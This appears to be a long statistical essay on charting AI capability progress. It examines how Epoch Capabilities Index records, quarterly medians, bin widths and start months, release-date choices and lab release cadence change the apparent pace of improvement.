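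Fitting a line only to records also makes progress look more regular than it is across all models. METR tested 28 models for its study of time horizons but fitted its trend to the 15 it classed as state of the art. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), release date explained 98% of the variation in those 15 models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Part of that close fit comes from the selection, because records rise with time by definition, and even records from random scores would correlate with their dates.

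### The quarterly medians

Grouping the models by release quarter directly tests whether the pool is smooth. For each quarter, the table shows the frontier on the last day and the median ECI of the models released, with the four Qwen models moved to November 2024.

| Quarter | Models | Median | Change | Frontier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 13 | 111.6 | – | 126.5 | – |
| Q2 2024 | 18 | 122.0 | +10.4 | 130.0 | +3.5 |
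| Q3 2024 | 15 | 127.5 | +5.5 | 136.6 | +6.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 16 | 128.1 | +0.6 | 142.7 | +6.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 12 | 136.6 | +8.5 | 144.6 | +2.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 21 | 140.8 | +4.2 | 147.5 | +2.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 16 | 144.1 | +3.3 | 150.0 | +2.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 11 | 150.0 | +5.8 | 155.1 | +5.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 17 | 149.3 | −0.6 | 158.6 | +3.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 24 | 150.7 | +1.4 | 162.5 | +3.9 |
| Q3 2026 (to 13 August) | 17 | 155.2 | +4.5 | 162.5 | 0.0 |

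The median changes less regularly than the frontier. Its quarterly changes range from −0.6 to +10.4 points, and the frontier's from 0 to 6.6. The two also move at different times. The median made its largest gain in the second quarter of 2024, when the frontier rose by only 3.5 points. It hardly moved in the fourth quarter, when o1 raised the frontier by 6.0 points.

Some of this unevenness is noise, since each quarter has only 11 to 24 models. Correcting Epoch's original dates for the four Qwen models moved the medians for the last two quarters of 2024 by about two points each, from 125.7 and 130.1, so changes of that size mean little.

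The jump of 10.4 points is too large for that explanation. A drop in the share of small models accounts for little of the jump. Seven of the 13 models in the first quarter had at most 16 billion parameters, compared with eight of the 18 in the second. If that share had stayed the same, the average score would still have risen by 8.9 points instead of 10.0.

The main change was in which small models came out. They averaged 100.6 in the first quarter and 113.4 in the second. Three of those in the first quarter were StarCoder 2 models, which were built for programming. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being good at their specialty. Leaving programming models out of both quarters reduces the jump in the median from 10.4 points to 6.5.

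The median rose by 8.5 points in early 2025, mostly because of models without reasoning, such as new versions of Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and because small models disappeared from the data. Reasoning models also became more common as other developers followed o1 with their own, going from one of 16 models in the fourth quarter of 2024 to five of 12 in the next. But if you leave reasoning models out of both quarters, the median still rises by 8.2 points.

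In the first quarter of 2026 the overall median fell from 150.0 to 149.3, even though the medians for leading and other developers both rose. The median for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models rose from 151.0 to 154.6, and the median for all other models rose from 146.1 to 147.0. The overall median fell because the other developers' share of releases grew from three of 11 to eight of 17, an example of Simpson's paradox.

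Prices show similar jumps. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of what developers charge for a given level of capability, using models of all levels rather than only the best. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but half of the total fall came in February and September 2025. In the months with the largest movements, almost all of the change came from newly listed models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, rather than from price changes to models already on sale.

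### What a pooled average means

A model's score doesn't improve after its release, apart from small changes when Epoch refits the index, so the quarterly median moves only because different models come out. The median describes a typical new release among those Epoch has tested. Each release counts equally, however many people use it, so a design released in six sizes counts six times.

The tested models are a small part of the market. Zhu collected prices for 3,208 models, but only 500 of them had a capability estimate. Epoch's table has 230 models. A dataset with more small models would have lower medians and probably different jumps.

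Within these limits, the pool can show how far a typical release is behind the best model. In mid-2026 the gap was about seven points. In every quarter since the start of 2025, the median release scored about as high as the best model of three to six months earlier. The best open-weight models lag by a similar time, although the median here also counts small models from the leading labs.

The pool's median doesn't show what the best system can do. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the median rose by 4.5 points, but there was still no better model available than Claude Fable 5. In late 2024, the best available model improved greatly while the typical new release stayed about the same.

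This is also why critics object that pooling hides real breaks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on records and other series of leading models. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. The quarterly medians would show the break in the wrong place, because they rose by only 6.1 points in the two quarters when o1-mini and o1 added 12.7 to the frontier, and their largest jumps had other causes.

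The objection is right about averages, but using only records also has a drawback. The example has 18 records among 230 models, so a frontier chart ignores 92% of the data. Many trend estimates also leave out models that didn't set records. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated the capabilities of 179 models but based its forecast only on those that had set records.

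The other models can help show whether a step was more than a lucky score. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, and o1-preview scored 135.8, less than a point below o1-mini. Within seven months, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each released a model that scored higher than o1-mini. Of these three, a chart of records shows only Google DeepMind's, because the other two scored below o1. Some methods, such as quantile regression, use every model without averaging them. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of the models should lie below, so it can follow the top of the scatter.

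## How monthly, quarterly and yearly bins change the picture

Many charts of AI progress divide time into equal bins, such as months, quarters or years, and plot one value per bin instead of a point for every model. Binned charts are easier to read, but their shape depends on how wide the bins are, where they start and which score the analyst picks for each one. These choices can make the same 18 ECI records look like a slowdown or a speed-up.

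### Two rules for filling a bin

Under the carry-forward rule, each bin shows the frontier on its last day. If no new model beat the record during the bin, the old score carries over. Under the best-in-bin rule, each bin shows the best score among the models released within it, and earlier models don't count. For bin *k*,

carry-forward value *C*ₖ = *F*(last day of bin *k*)

best-in-bin value *B*ₖ = the largest *sᵢ* among models released in bin *k*

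A simple relation connects the two:

*C*ₖ = the larger of *C*ₖ₋₁ and *B*ₖ

If a bin contains a record, the last one is both the best model in that bin and the best so far, so the two rules give the same value. They differ only during plateaus, when a bin contains no record. The best-in-bin value is then lower, unless a new model exactly ties the old best.

GPT-4's long lead shows how large the difference can be. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data.

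| Quarter | Best new model | Best-in-bin | Carry-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| Q2 2023 | GPT-4 (June update) | 121.9 | 126.2 |
| Q3 2023 | Claude Instant | 121.1 | 126.2 |
| Q4 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 118.3 | 126.2 |
| Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 126.5 |

The carry-forward line is flat for the rest of 2023 and then rises by 0.3 points. The best-in-bin line falls by 7.9 points and then rises by 8.2. It falls because other developers were still catching up with GPT-4, and OpenAI's own June update scored 4.3 points below the original. Someone who saw only this second line might wrongly conclude that AI got worse in 2023 and then had a breakthrough.

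Monthly best-in-bin values are more erratic because some months have very few releases. They fell in 14 of the 39 months from April 2023 to June 2026. The largest drop was in April 2023, from 126.2 to 94.3, when the best new model in the data was Falcon-7B. In January 2026 the data contain only one new model, Kimi K2.5, so the monthly value fell by 6.9 points and then rose by 8.0 in February. October 2023 has no value because the data contain no models from that month, so the analyst has to leave a gap or draw a line across it.

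The carry-forward rule suits a chart of the best AI available at each date, while the best-in-bin rule suits a chart of the best new release in each bin. A title such as "best model by quarter" could describe either chart.

### Wider bins merge steps

From April 2023 to June 2026, the frontier was flat in 22 of 39 months but in only 3 of 13 quarters. It rose in every full calendar year after 2023. The table shows how the carry-forward values change as the bins get wider.

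| Bin width | Bins | Flat bins | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 39 | 22 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Quarter | 13 | 3 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Calendar year (2024 and 2025) | 2 | 0 | 12.4 | 16.5 |

Monthly bins keep all 17 steps, because no two records came in the same month, and only move each step to the end of its month. Quarterly bins merge the 17 steps into ten. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro added 0.3, 2.8 and 2.0 points, which a quarterly chart shows as one rise of 5.1 points. Yearly bins merge the six steps of 2024 into one and the seven steps of 2025 into another. A line through the yearly values has no plateaus, and the two rises are similar enough in size to look like fairly steady progress.

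Whether a plateau survives depends on its length compared with the bin:

- A plateau shorter than one bin can never produce a flat bin.
- A plateau at least twice as long as a bin always produces one, because a whole bin must fit inside it.
- For lengths in between, the result depends on where the bin edges fall.

Only three of the 17 completed plateaus lasted longer than a quarter. GPT-4's 352-day lead produced three flat quarters. The other two plateaus lasted 96 and 104 days, and neither happened to cover a full calendar quarter. Because the longest plateau was 13 days short of a year, an annual chart of this frontier can't show a flat year, whatever date its years start on.

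The pace of records since GPT-4's plateau, one every 52 days on average, gives a rough idea of how many flat bins to expect. If records came at random times at that rate, the chance that a bin of *w* days contains no record would be

*e*^(−*w*/52)

If records arrived at random, averaging one every 52 days, the chance of a period with no new record would be about 56% for a month, 17% for a quarter and 0.1% for a year. The real records were somewhat more evenly spaced. From March 2024 to June 2026, 12 of 28 months (43%) had no new record, but all nine full quarters had at least one. A monthly chart would therefore look jerky and a yearly one smooth even if nothing about AI progress had changed over the period, because a month is often too short to include a record, while a year almost always includes several.

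### Where the year starts

A yearly chart can use years that end in any month. Companies report financial years that don't end in December, and an analyst may count years back from the latest data. For the ECI frontier, the ending month changes the apparent direction of the trend.

| Years end in | Gain in year to 2024 | Gain in year to 2025 | Gain in year to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.3 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
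| June | 3.8 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| September | 10.5 | 13.4 | – |
| December | 16.5 | 12.4 | – |

The same frontier can appear to slow down or speed up depending on the month in which each yearly bin ends. With calendar years, the gain falls from 16.5 points in 2024 to 12.4 in 2025, which looks like slowing. With years that end in June, the gain rises from 3.8 points to 17.5 and then stays high at 15.0. Years that end in September show a moderate speed-up.

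Most of the difference comes from two large steps, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December 2024. Calendar years put both in 2024. Years that end in June put both in the year to June 2025, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and leave most of GPT-4's plateau in the year before. Years that end in September put o1-mini in one year and o1 in the next.

The calendar-year result depends heavily on one release. If OpenAI had released o1 15 days later, on 1 January 2025, the frontier would have gained 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025, and the apparent slowdown would have become a large acceleration.

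Quarterly gains also depend on when the quarters start. The frontier rose by 3.5 points in the first quarter of 2026 and by 3.9 in the second, which looks steady. If each quarter starts a month later, the frontier rises by 6.6 points from February to April and by only 0.8 from May to July. The 6.6-point gain is as large as o1-mini's step, but it combines three ordinary steps, from GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

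Bins can also distort the speed of progress if an analyst treats the best models of two neighbouring years as a year apart. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, came out in March, and o1, the best of 2024, came out 21 months later, in December. Measured between release dates, the gain was 9.3 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and 12.6 from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro. The second period is now the faster one because this calculation includes the frontier's whole 2023 plateau, which the calendar-year gain for 2024 leaves out.

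### Block maxima

Statisticians call the best value in each bin a block maximum. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) describes the standard method, which divides the observation period into non-overlapping blocks of equal length and keeps only the highest observation in each. Engineers use these maxima to estimate how high a rare flood could be. If the observations come from one fixed distribution, then under fairly general conditions the maxima of long blocks approximately follow an extreme value distribution, such as the Gumbel distribution.

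The paper compares block maxima, the highest values in each bin, with a method that keeps every observation above a high threshold. Block maxima miss some high observations and may retain lower ones. In the ECI, quarterly maxima include Claude 2.1, which scored 118.3, because it was the best new model of a weak quarter, but leave out GPT-4o, which set a record of 128.8, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it later in the same quarter.

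The number of observations in a block also matters. For Gumbel noise with scale *b*, the best of *r* independent draws is higher on average than a single draw by

*b* × ln *r*

Doubling the number of releases in a quarter therefore raises its expected best score by 0.69*b*, even if the models are no better. If *b* is two points, as estimated earlier, the increase is 1.4 points. It is probably smaller when most of the extra releases are small models.

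Extreme value theory is little help with the frontier because AI scores trend strongly upward, so they don't come from one fixed distribution, and each carry-forward value depends on all the bins before it. An analyst would have to remove the trend before fitting an extreme value distribution, and yearly bins would leave only three or four values to fit.

The theory doesn't give an obvious bin width either. According to *An improved method for the estimation of the Gumbel distribution parameters* (2019), block maxima may be the better choice when the data are seasonal or the blocks appear naturally. Years are natural blocks for river floods, but AI releases have no equally clear cycle. Researchers are still studying how to choose a block length, as in *How long should a block be?* (2026).

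Statisticians can avoid choosing where blocks start by using sliding blocks, which cover every possible stretch of a given length. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024) develops ways to measure the uncertainty of estimates from such blocks. An analyst can apply the same idea to the frontier by calculating, at the end of each month, how much it rose over the previous 12 months.

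On the ECI, this 12-month gain was 3.8 points in August 2024 and 16.5 in December 2024. It peaked at 20.0 in August 2025, fell to 12.4 that December and rose to 15.0 in June 2026. Both the slowdown and the leap from the table appear in this series, at different points.

Sliding windows also have a drawback, because each step affects the series twice, when it enters the window and when it leaves a year later. The 12-month gain fell from 20.0 to 13.4 points between August and September 2025 only because o1-mini's 6.6-point step had become more than a year old.

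### Release dates near a bin edge

A small change in a model's release date can move its step into another bin. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date as 31 March 2025 in its September data and 9 April in its earlier data. With the March date, the frontier rises by 2.0 points in the first quarter and 2.9 in the second. With the April date, it stays flat in the first quarter and rises by 4.8 points in the second, which increases the number of flat quarters since April 2023 from three to four.

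The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a third date for the same model, 25 March. With that date, the quarterly and monthly charts are the same as in the September data.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the release date can affect the result under one rule but not the other. The September data list its first version as "Nov 2023" but give a release date of 25 January 2024. In the METR results in Epoch AI's earlier data, the November preview is dated 6 November 2023 and a later preview is dated 25 January 2024. The September data may have paired the first version's name with the later version's date.

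If GPT-4 Turbo is dated to November, the best-in-bin value for the fourth quarter of 2023 increases from 118.3 to 126.0. That quarter then shows a rise of 4.9 points over the previous one, and the rise in the next quarter shrinks from 8.2 points to half a point. The carry-forward values are the same with either date, because GPT-4 Turbo's score of 125.98 is just below GPT-4's 126.19.

The carry-forward rule is less robust to a wrong date when the misdated model would have set a record. The earlier data list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The single entry in the earlier data therefore seems to combine the September version's score with a date close to the May version's release.

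That combination made Gemini 1.5 Pro a record in the earlier data and prevented Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June with a score of 130.0, from setting one. With the May date and the newer score, the frontier would gain 6.2 points in the second quarter of 2024 and 4.0 in the third, instead of 3.5 and 6.6. The larger gain would then come in the quarter before o1-mini's release instead of the same quarter. For years ending in June, the gains would be 6.5, 14.8 and 15.0 points instead of 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0, so the pace would no longer appear to fall in the last year.

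Staged launches make some release dates ambiguous. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Because this happened in early September, either date would put the model in the same quarter. A similar launch in the last days of a quarter could fall in either of two bins, depending on whether "release" means first access for any customer or access for the general public.

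### Unfinished bins

The last bin on a chart is often incomplete because the analyst collected the data before the bin ended. The September data stop at 13 August 2026, less than halfway through the third quarter. The frontier was flat over those weeks, and the best new model, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6. A chart of the best new score in each quarter would show a fall of 0.9 points from the second quarter, the first fall since 2023.

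Such a result is weak evidence of a slowdown. Only 44 days of the quarter had passed, and if records come at random times, 52 days apart on average, there is a 43% chance of seeing none in 44 days. The result soon changed. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, had results for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, two days after Epoch AI's access date. Lee gives Astra an ECI of 166. Allowing for small shifts between the two fits, the frontier gained roughly three points in the quarter, about as much as in each of the previous two quarters.

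This problem affects yearly charts more, because a year takes longer to finish. In the September data, the calendar-year gains are 16.5 points for 2024, 12.4 for 2025 and 7.4 for 2026 so far. A bar chart of these gains would suggest a steady decline. Converting the 2026 gain to an annual rate helps, but the rate depends on the end date. It is 12.0 points a year if the calculation runs from 1 January to the last model in the data, on 13 August, and 16.9 if it stops at the last record, on 9 June. The second rate is too high because it leaves out the unfinished plateau that followed.

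In any kind of data, a leftover block can be much shorter than the others. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), for example, divides a long historical series into 100-year blocks, but the last covers only 2001 to 2014. An extreme event has far less time to occur in 14 years than in 100, so that block's maximum is likely to be lower for this reason alone.

A bin's value may change even after the bin ends. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model without a score is most likely waiting to reach the minimum of four benchmark results. A model released in the last days of a quarter may therefore enter the data weeks later. Scores can also change. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October.

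### The AI Index's yearly charts

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* uses yearly bins. It reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. SWE-bench tests whether a system can repair real software, using problems from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

With two values, the chart can only be a straight line. That line could reflect a steady climb, one large jump, or a long stall followed by a burst of small improvements. The report's own leaderboard chart shows some results in between, from ten other systems on the same version of the test. They scored from 53.2% to 64.6%, and four have version dates from December 2024 in their names. Some of these systems may have set records, but none appears in the yearly figures.

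The gap between the two values is also not exactly a year and could be up to 14 months. Researchers introduced SWE-bench in October 2023, so the 2023 bin covers three months at most. The 71.7% belongs to OpenAI's o3, which the report lists as a beta version of 20 December 2024, available for safety testing. Epoch AI instead dates o3 to its wider release on 16 April 2025, which would exclude it from the 2024 bin. The next-best system on the leaderboard chart, built on o1, scored 64.6%.

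The gain on SWE-bench is very large either way, but on the ECI the same choice would substantially change the comparison between years. If the December 2024 version of o3 was as capable as the one OpenAI released in April 2025, counting it from December would raise the frontier's gain in 2024 from 16.5 points to 20.9 and cut the gain in 2025 from 12.4 to 8.0. The yearly gain would then fall by more than half from 2024 to 2025, instead of by about a quarter.

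The 2026 edition has a yearly chart that compares the best model of each year with human performance, so it uses a best-in-bin rule. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that people have checked, the best model goes from about 60% of the human level in 2024 to almost 100% in 2025. The chart must have used a 2024 score lower than o3's 71.7%, because the human baseline can be at most 100% and o3's score would therefore be at least 71.7% of it. Perhaps the newer edition no longer counts o3 as a 2024 model.

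Another chart in the 2026 edition gives a best score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified as of February 2026, only five points above the 71.7% in the previous edition. The yearly chart shows a gain of about 40 points, but it plots scores as a percentage of human performance, not as the share of problems solved. The 76.8% is also limited to systems that use one standard agent program, the software that lets a model edit and run code, while the older score had no such restriction.

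Bin widths also vary between charts within the 2026 edition. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, has monthly values that rise from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, has one value for 2024 and one for 2025. Monthly values can show fast and flat months, but two yearly values give only a single slope, so readers can't tell from these charts which kind of ability improves more smoothly.

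### What to state on a chart

Readers can correct for most of these effects if the chart gives enough information. The caption should state the bin width, the starting month and the rule for filling each bin. It should also give the source of the scores and release dates, the day the analyst downloaded them, and how the analyst counted previews and staged launches. An unfinished bin needs a different colour or a dashed line, with the date of the last model it includes. If the chart plots the best score in each bin, showing the number of models per bin helps readers tell which low points come from a lack of releases.

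For the ECI example, a caption could read:

*Highest ECI score of any model released by the end of each calendar quarter, April 2023 to June 2026. Scores and release dates come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The chart leaves out the unfinished third quarter of 2026.*

Before describing a trend, the analyst should try starting the bins in a different month and report the result if the conclusion changes. A frontier with only 18 records leaves room to mark each record's release date along the bottom of the chart, which would show the plateaus that the bins hide.

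## How the timing of releases sets the size of steps

Labs choose when to release models, and those dates affect the height of the steps even when an analyst plots every record on its exact day instead of grouping records into bins.

A lab goes on improving its models between releases, so each release is a sample of progress that outsiders can't otherwise see. If the lab's best internal model improves at a steady rate *r*, and the lab releases it after a gap of *g*, then

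step = *r* × *g*

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, one release every six months gives steps of 7 points, and one every six weeks gives steps of 1.6 points. Halving the time between releases halves the size of each step and doubles the number of steps, so the frontier still rises 14 points a year.

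This only works if nearly every release beats the one before, as a lab's flagships usually do. In the drift model with a slow trend, by contrast, more frequent releases barely change the height of the steps.

The formula also assumes that labs release every model the same length of time after finishing it. Suppose a lab finishes two models 49 days apart, and the second is 1.9 points better. If a safety review delays the second model by 30 days, it comes out 79 days after the first. The apparent rate of progress drops from about 14 points a year to about 9, even though the lab's research didn't slow down.

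### OpenAI's own frontier

OpenAI has released enough record-setting models to test the formula on a single lab. The table shows every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 Pro that beat all earlier OpenAI models in Epoch's September data. It includes the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's best at the time but scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column shows the step that steady progress of 14 points a year would produce, starting from o1-mini.

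| Model | Release date | ECI | Days since last | Step | Step at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 392 | 1.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 34 | 1.2 | – |
| GPT-4o (August) | 6 Aug 2024 | 129.05 | 85 | 0.3 | – |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 37 | 7.6 | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
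| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 120 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 65 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

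After o1-mini, the formula works fairly well on average. The gaps before o1 and o3 averaged 108 days, and the steps averaged 5.2 points. The next seven gaps averaged 53 days, and the steps averaged 2.1 points. The steps shrank by 60%, mostly because the gaps were shorter. OpenAI's rate of progress fell by only 18%, from 17.6 points a year to 14.4.

It is much worse at predicting single steps. Seven of the gaps since o1-mini were between 28 and 65 days, yet the steps that followed them ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of these errors cancel out. GPT-5 Pro's step was two points smaller than expected for its gap and GPT-5.2 Pro's was more than two points larger, but together they total 5.1 points, close to the expected 4.8.

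Timing can't explain the size of o1-mini's step. At the later, faster rate, a gap of 37 days would give a step of 1.4 points, but the actual step was 7.6. The 37 days aren't a good measure of the work behind the model, though, because OpenAI must have been developing its reasoning models alongside GPT-4o for much longer.

OpenAI's progress would have looked far more abrupt if it had skipped some releases. Suppose it had released only o1-mini, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and not the five models in between. Its frontier would have started and ended at the same scores on the same dates, but it would have risen in four steps averaging 6.3 points, the first of them 10.4 points, instead of nine steps averaging 2.8 points.

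OpenAI's next record took longer because GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. It came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that gap gives a step of 5.1 points. Lee's score of 166 for Astra suggests a step of about four, though it comes from a later fit of the index. OpenAI described Astra as the product of "years of research and big bets", but the resulting gain appears on the chart on a single day. The same release can produce no step on a different index, as on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61.

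### Labs replacing their own models

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. In the table of 18 records, a lab replaced its own model in eight of those 17 changes, and that lab was OpenAI each time, so "changed hands" does not always mean that one company overtook another.

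These eight replacements account for 17.1 of the 36.3 points the frontier gained. Their average step is 2.1 points, the same as for the nine changes in which one lab overtook another. OpenAI led for 216 days in 2025, from the release of o3 until the release of Gemini 3 Pro, but by Epoch's dates none of its four leading models in that period held the record for more than 61 days. If OpenAI had released only the first and last of them, the frontier would have had one step of 3.2 points instead of three smaller ones.

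The Decoder describes the recent jumps in capability as faster but smaller. Shorter gaps between releases also make jumps smaller, so smaller jumps don't by themselves mean slower progress. The rate of progress is the size of a step divided by the time since the last one, though dividing the sum of several steps by the total time they took gives a better measure.

### Point releases, Pro versions and effort settings

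Labs can also divide an advance into several releases. OpenAI gained 11.7 points in five steps between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, all within the GPT-5 series. Version numbers don't show how much new training went into each model, so a point release could be a small update or most of a new generation.

OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power on each answer than the standard models. GPT-5 Pro counts as a separate record, with a step of 0.3 points, only because Epoch dates it to 7 October 2025, around when OpenAI opened it to outside developers. ChatGPT Pro subscribers had been able to use it since GPT-5 launched on 7 August. If Epoch had used the August date, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro would have produced a single step of 2.8 points. In Epoch's data, the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.2 share a date, as do those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so each pair produced one step. If OpenAI had released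 GPT-5.5 Pro a month later, the standard GPT-5.5 would have set a record by 0.1 points, and the Pro version would have added another 3.0.

Counting Pro versions also affects the size of other labs' steps. Without OpenAI's Pro models, the frontier would have 16 records instead of 18. Claude Fable 5 would have had to beat the standard GPT-5.5's score of 158.7, so its step would have been 3.8 points instead of 0.8.

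Effort settings raise the same problem. Many models think for longer when the user chooses a higher setting, which often improves their scores. Epoch AI merges results across settings only for models with the same name and release date. A higher setting of GPT-5 therefore can't set a second record, but GPT-5 Pro could because it had its own name and a later date in the data. Dated versions of a model also count separately, so GPT-4o has three entries from 2024, at 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4.

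Artificial Analysis reports results for individual settings, such as "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "xhigh" for Claude Opus 5. On a chart with a separate point for each setting, a lab could set a new record just by adding a higher setting to an existing model.

### Release cadence in 2025 and 2026

Most counts show releases becoming much more frequent, though they disagree about the numbers:

- Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted a frontier model from the major labs every 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026.
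- A chart in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined average went from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026.
- The Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the average release cycle of American and Chinese developers at 44 days since April 2026, a third of its earlier length, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026).

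The counts differ in which developers they include and what they treat as a major model. They also combine the effect of labs releasing more often with the effect of new developers joining, which raises the industry's release rate even if no lab speeds up. Segreto asks whether the acceleration holds for individual companies, and the step formula also requires the gaps between each company's own releases.

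Epoch's September data give a partial answer. This table shows the average number of days per release date for the three labs that set records. It includes small models and counts a lab's same-day releases as one.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 13 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46 | 37 | 38 |
| Anthropic | 92 | 61 | 32 |
| Google | 61 | 30 | 38 |

All three labs released models more often in 2025 than in 2024, and only Anthropic sped up again in 2026. The data don't support the idea that every lab doubled its pace in 2026, though they may undercount recent releases that don't yet have enough benchmark scores.

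Even Anthropic's speed-up comes partly from having more product lines. 新智元 reports that the company's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. But its two most recent Opus models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, came 57 and 60 days after their predecessors. Those gaps are still shorter than the Opus line's 2025 average of 93 days.

Some changes in release timing have nothing to do with research. In August 2026, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to have paused, and pointed to a White House plan to vet leading models before their wide release. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI released models within three days. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said all the labs were speeding up, but attributed the burst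 partly to everyone returning from summer holidays.

More frequent releases can also reflect faster research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credits the use of AI in developing new models for both the lab's recent progress and its faster launch schedule. If the rate of progress doubles while the time between releases halves, the steps stay the same height. An analyst therefore needs scores as well as release counts to separate faster progress from more frequent releases.

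### How cadence affects fitted trends

When an analyst fits a straight line to records, each record counts once, so a month with three records has three times the weight of a month with one, and a month with none has no weight.

This matters when the rate of progress changes. If every record lies exactly on a straight line, any selection of points gives the same slope. GPT-4's long lead takes up 30% of the time between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, but contributes only the records at its two ends. The period since o1-mini takes up 54% of the time and contains 13 of the 18 records, or 72%. A line fitted to the records therefore gives the recent, faster period more weight than its length justifies.

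The same weighting can affect a test of how well a curve predicts later scores. If the analyst averages the errors over releases, small errors in a busy quarter can offset large errors over a long period with few releases. Epoch AI therefore calculated its forecast errors both per release and per day.

### Epoch's four ways of preparing the data

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check whether its conclusions about acceleration depended on such choices:

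- Records on release: one point for each record.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. A model can qualify without setting a record.
- Daily maximum: one value for every day, equal to the best score so far. This is the carry-forward rule with bins one day wide.
- Daily interpolation: one value for every day, taken from a straight line between each record and the next.

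The second way reduces the influence of Pro versions and other variants, but makes the result depend on how labs name their models. The last two give every day equal weight. They differ only between records, as the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro show:

| Date in 2026 | Daily maximum | Daily interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 158.55 | 158.55 |
| 19 March | 158.55 | 159.45 |
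| 2 April | 158.55 | 160.36 |
| 16 April | 158.55 | 161.26 |
| 23 April (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 161.71 | 161.71 |

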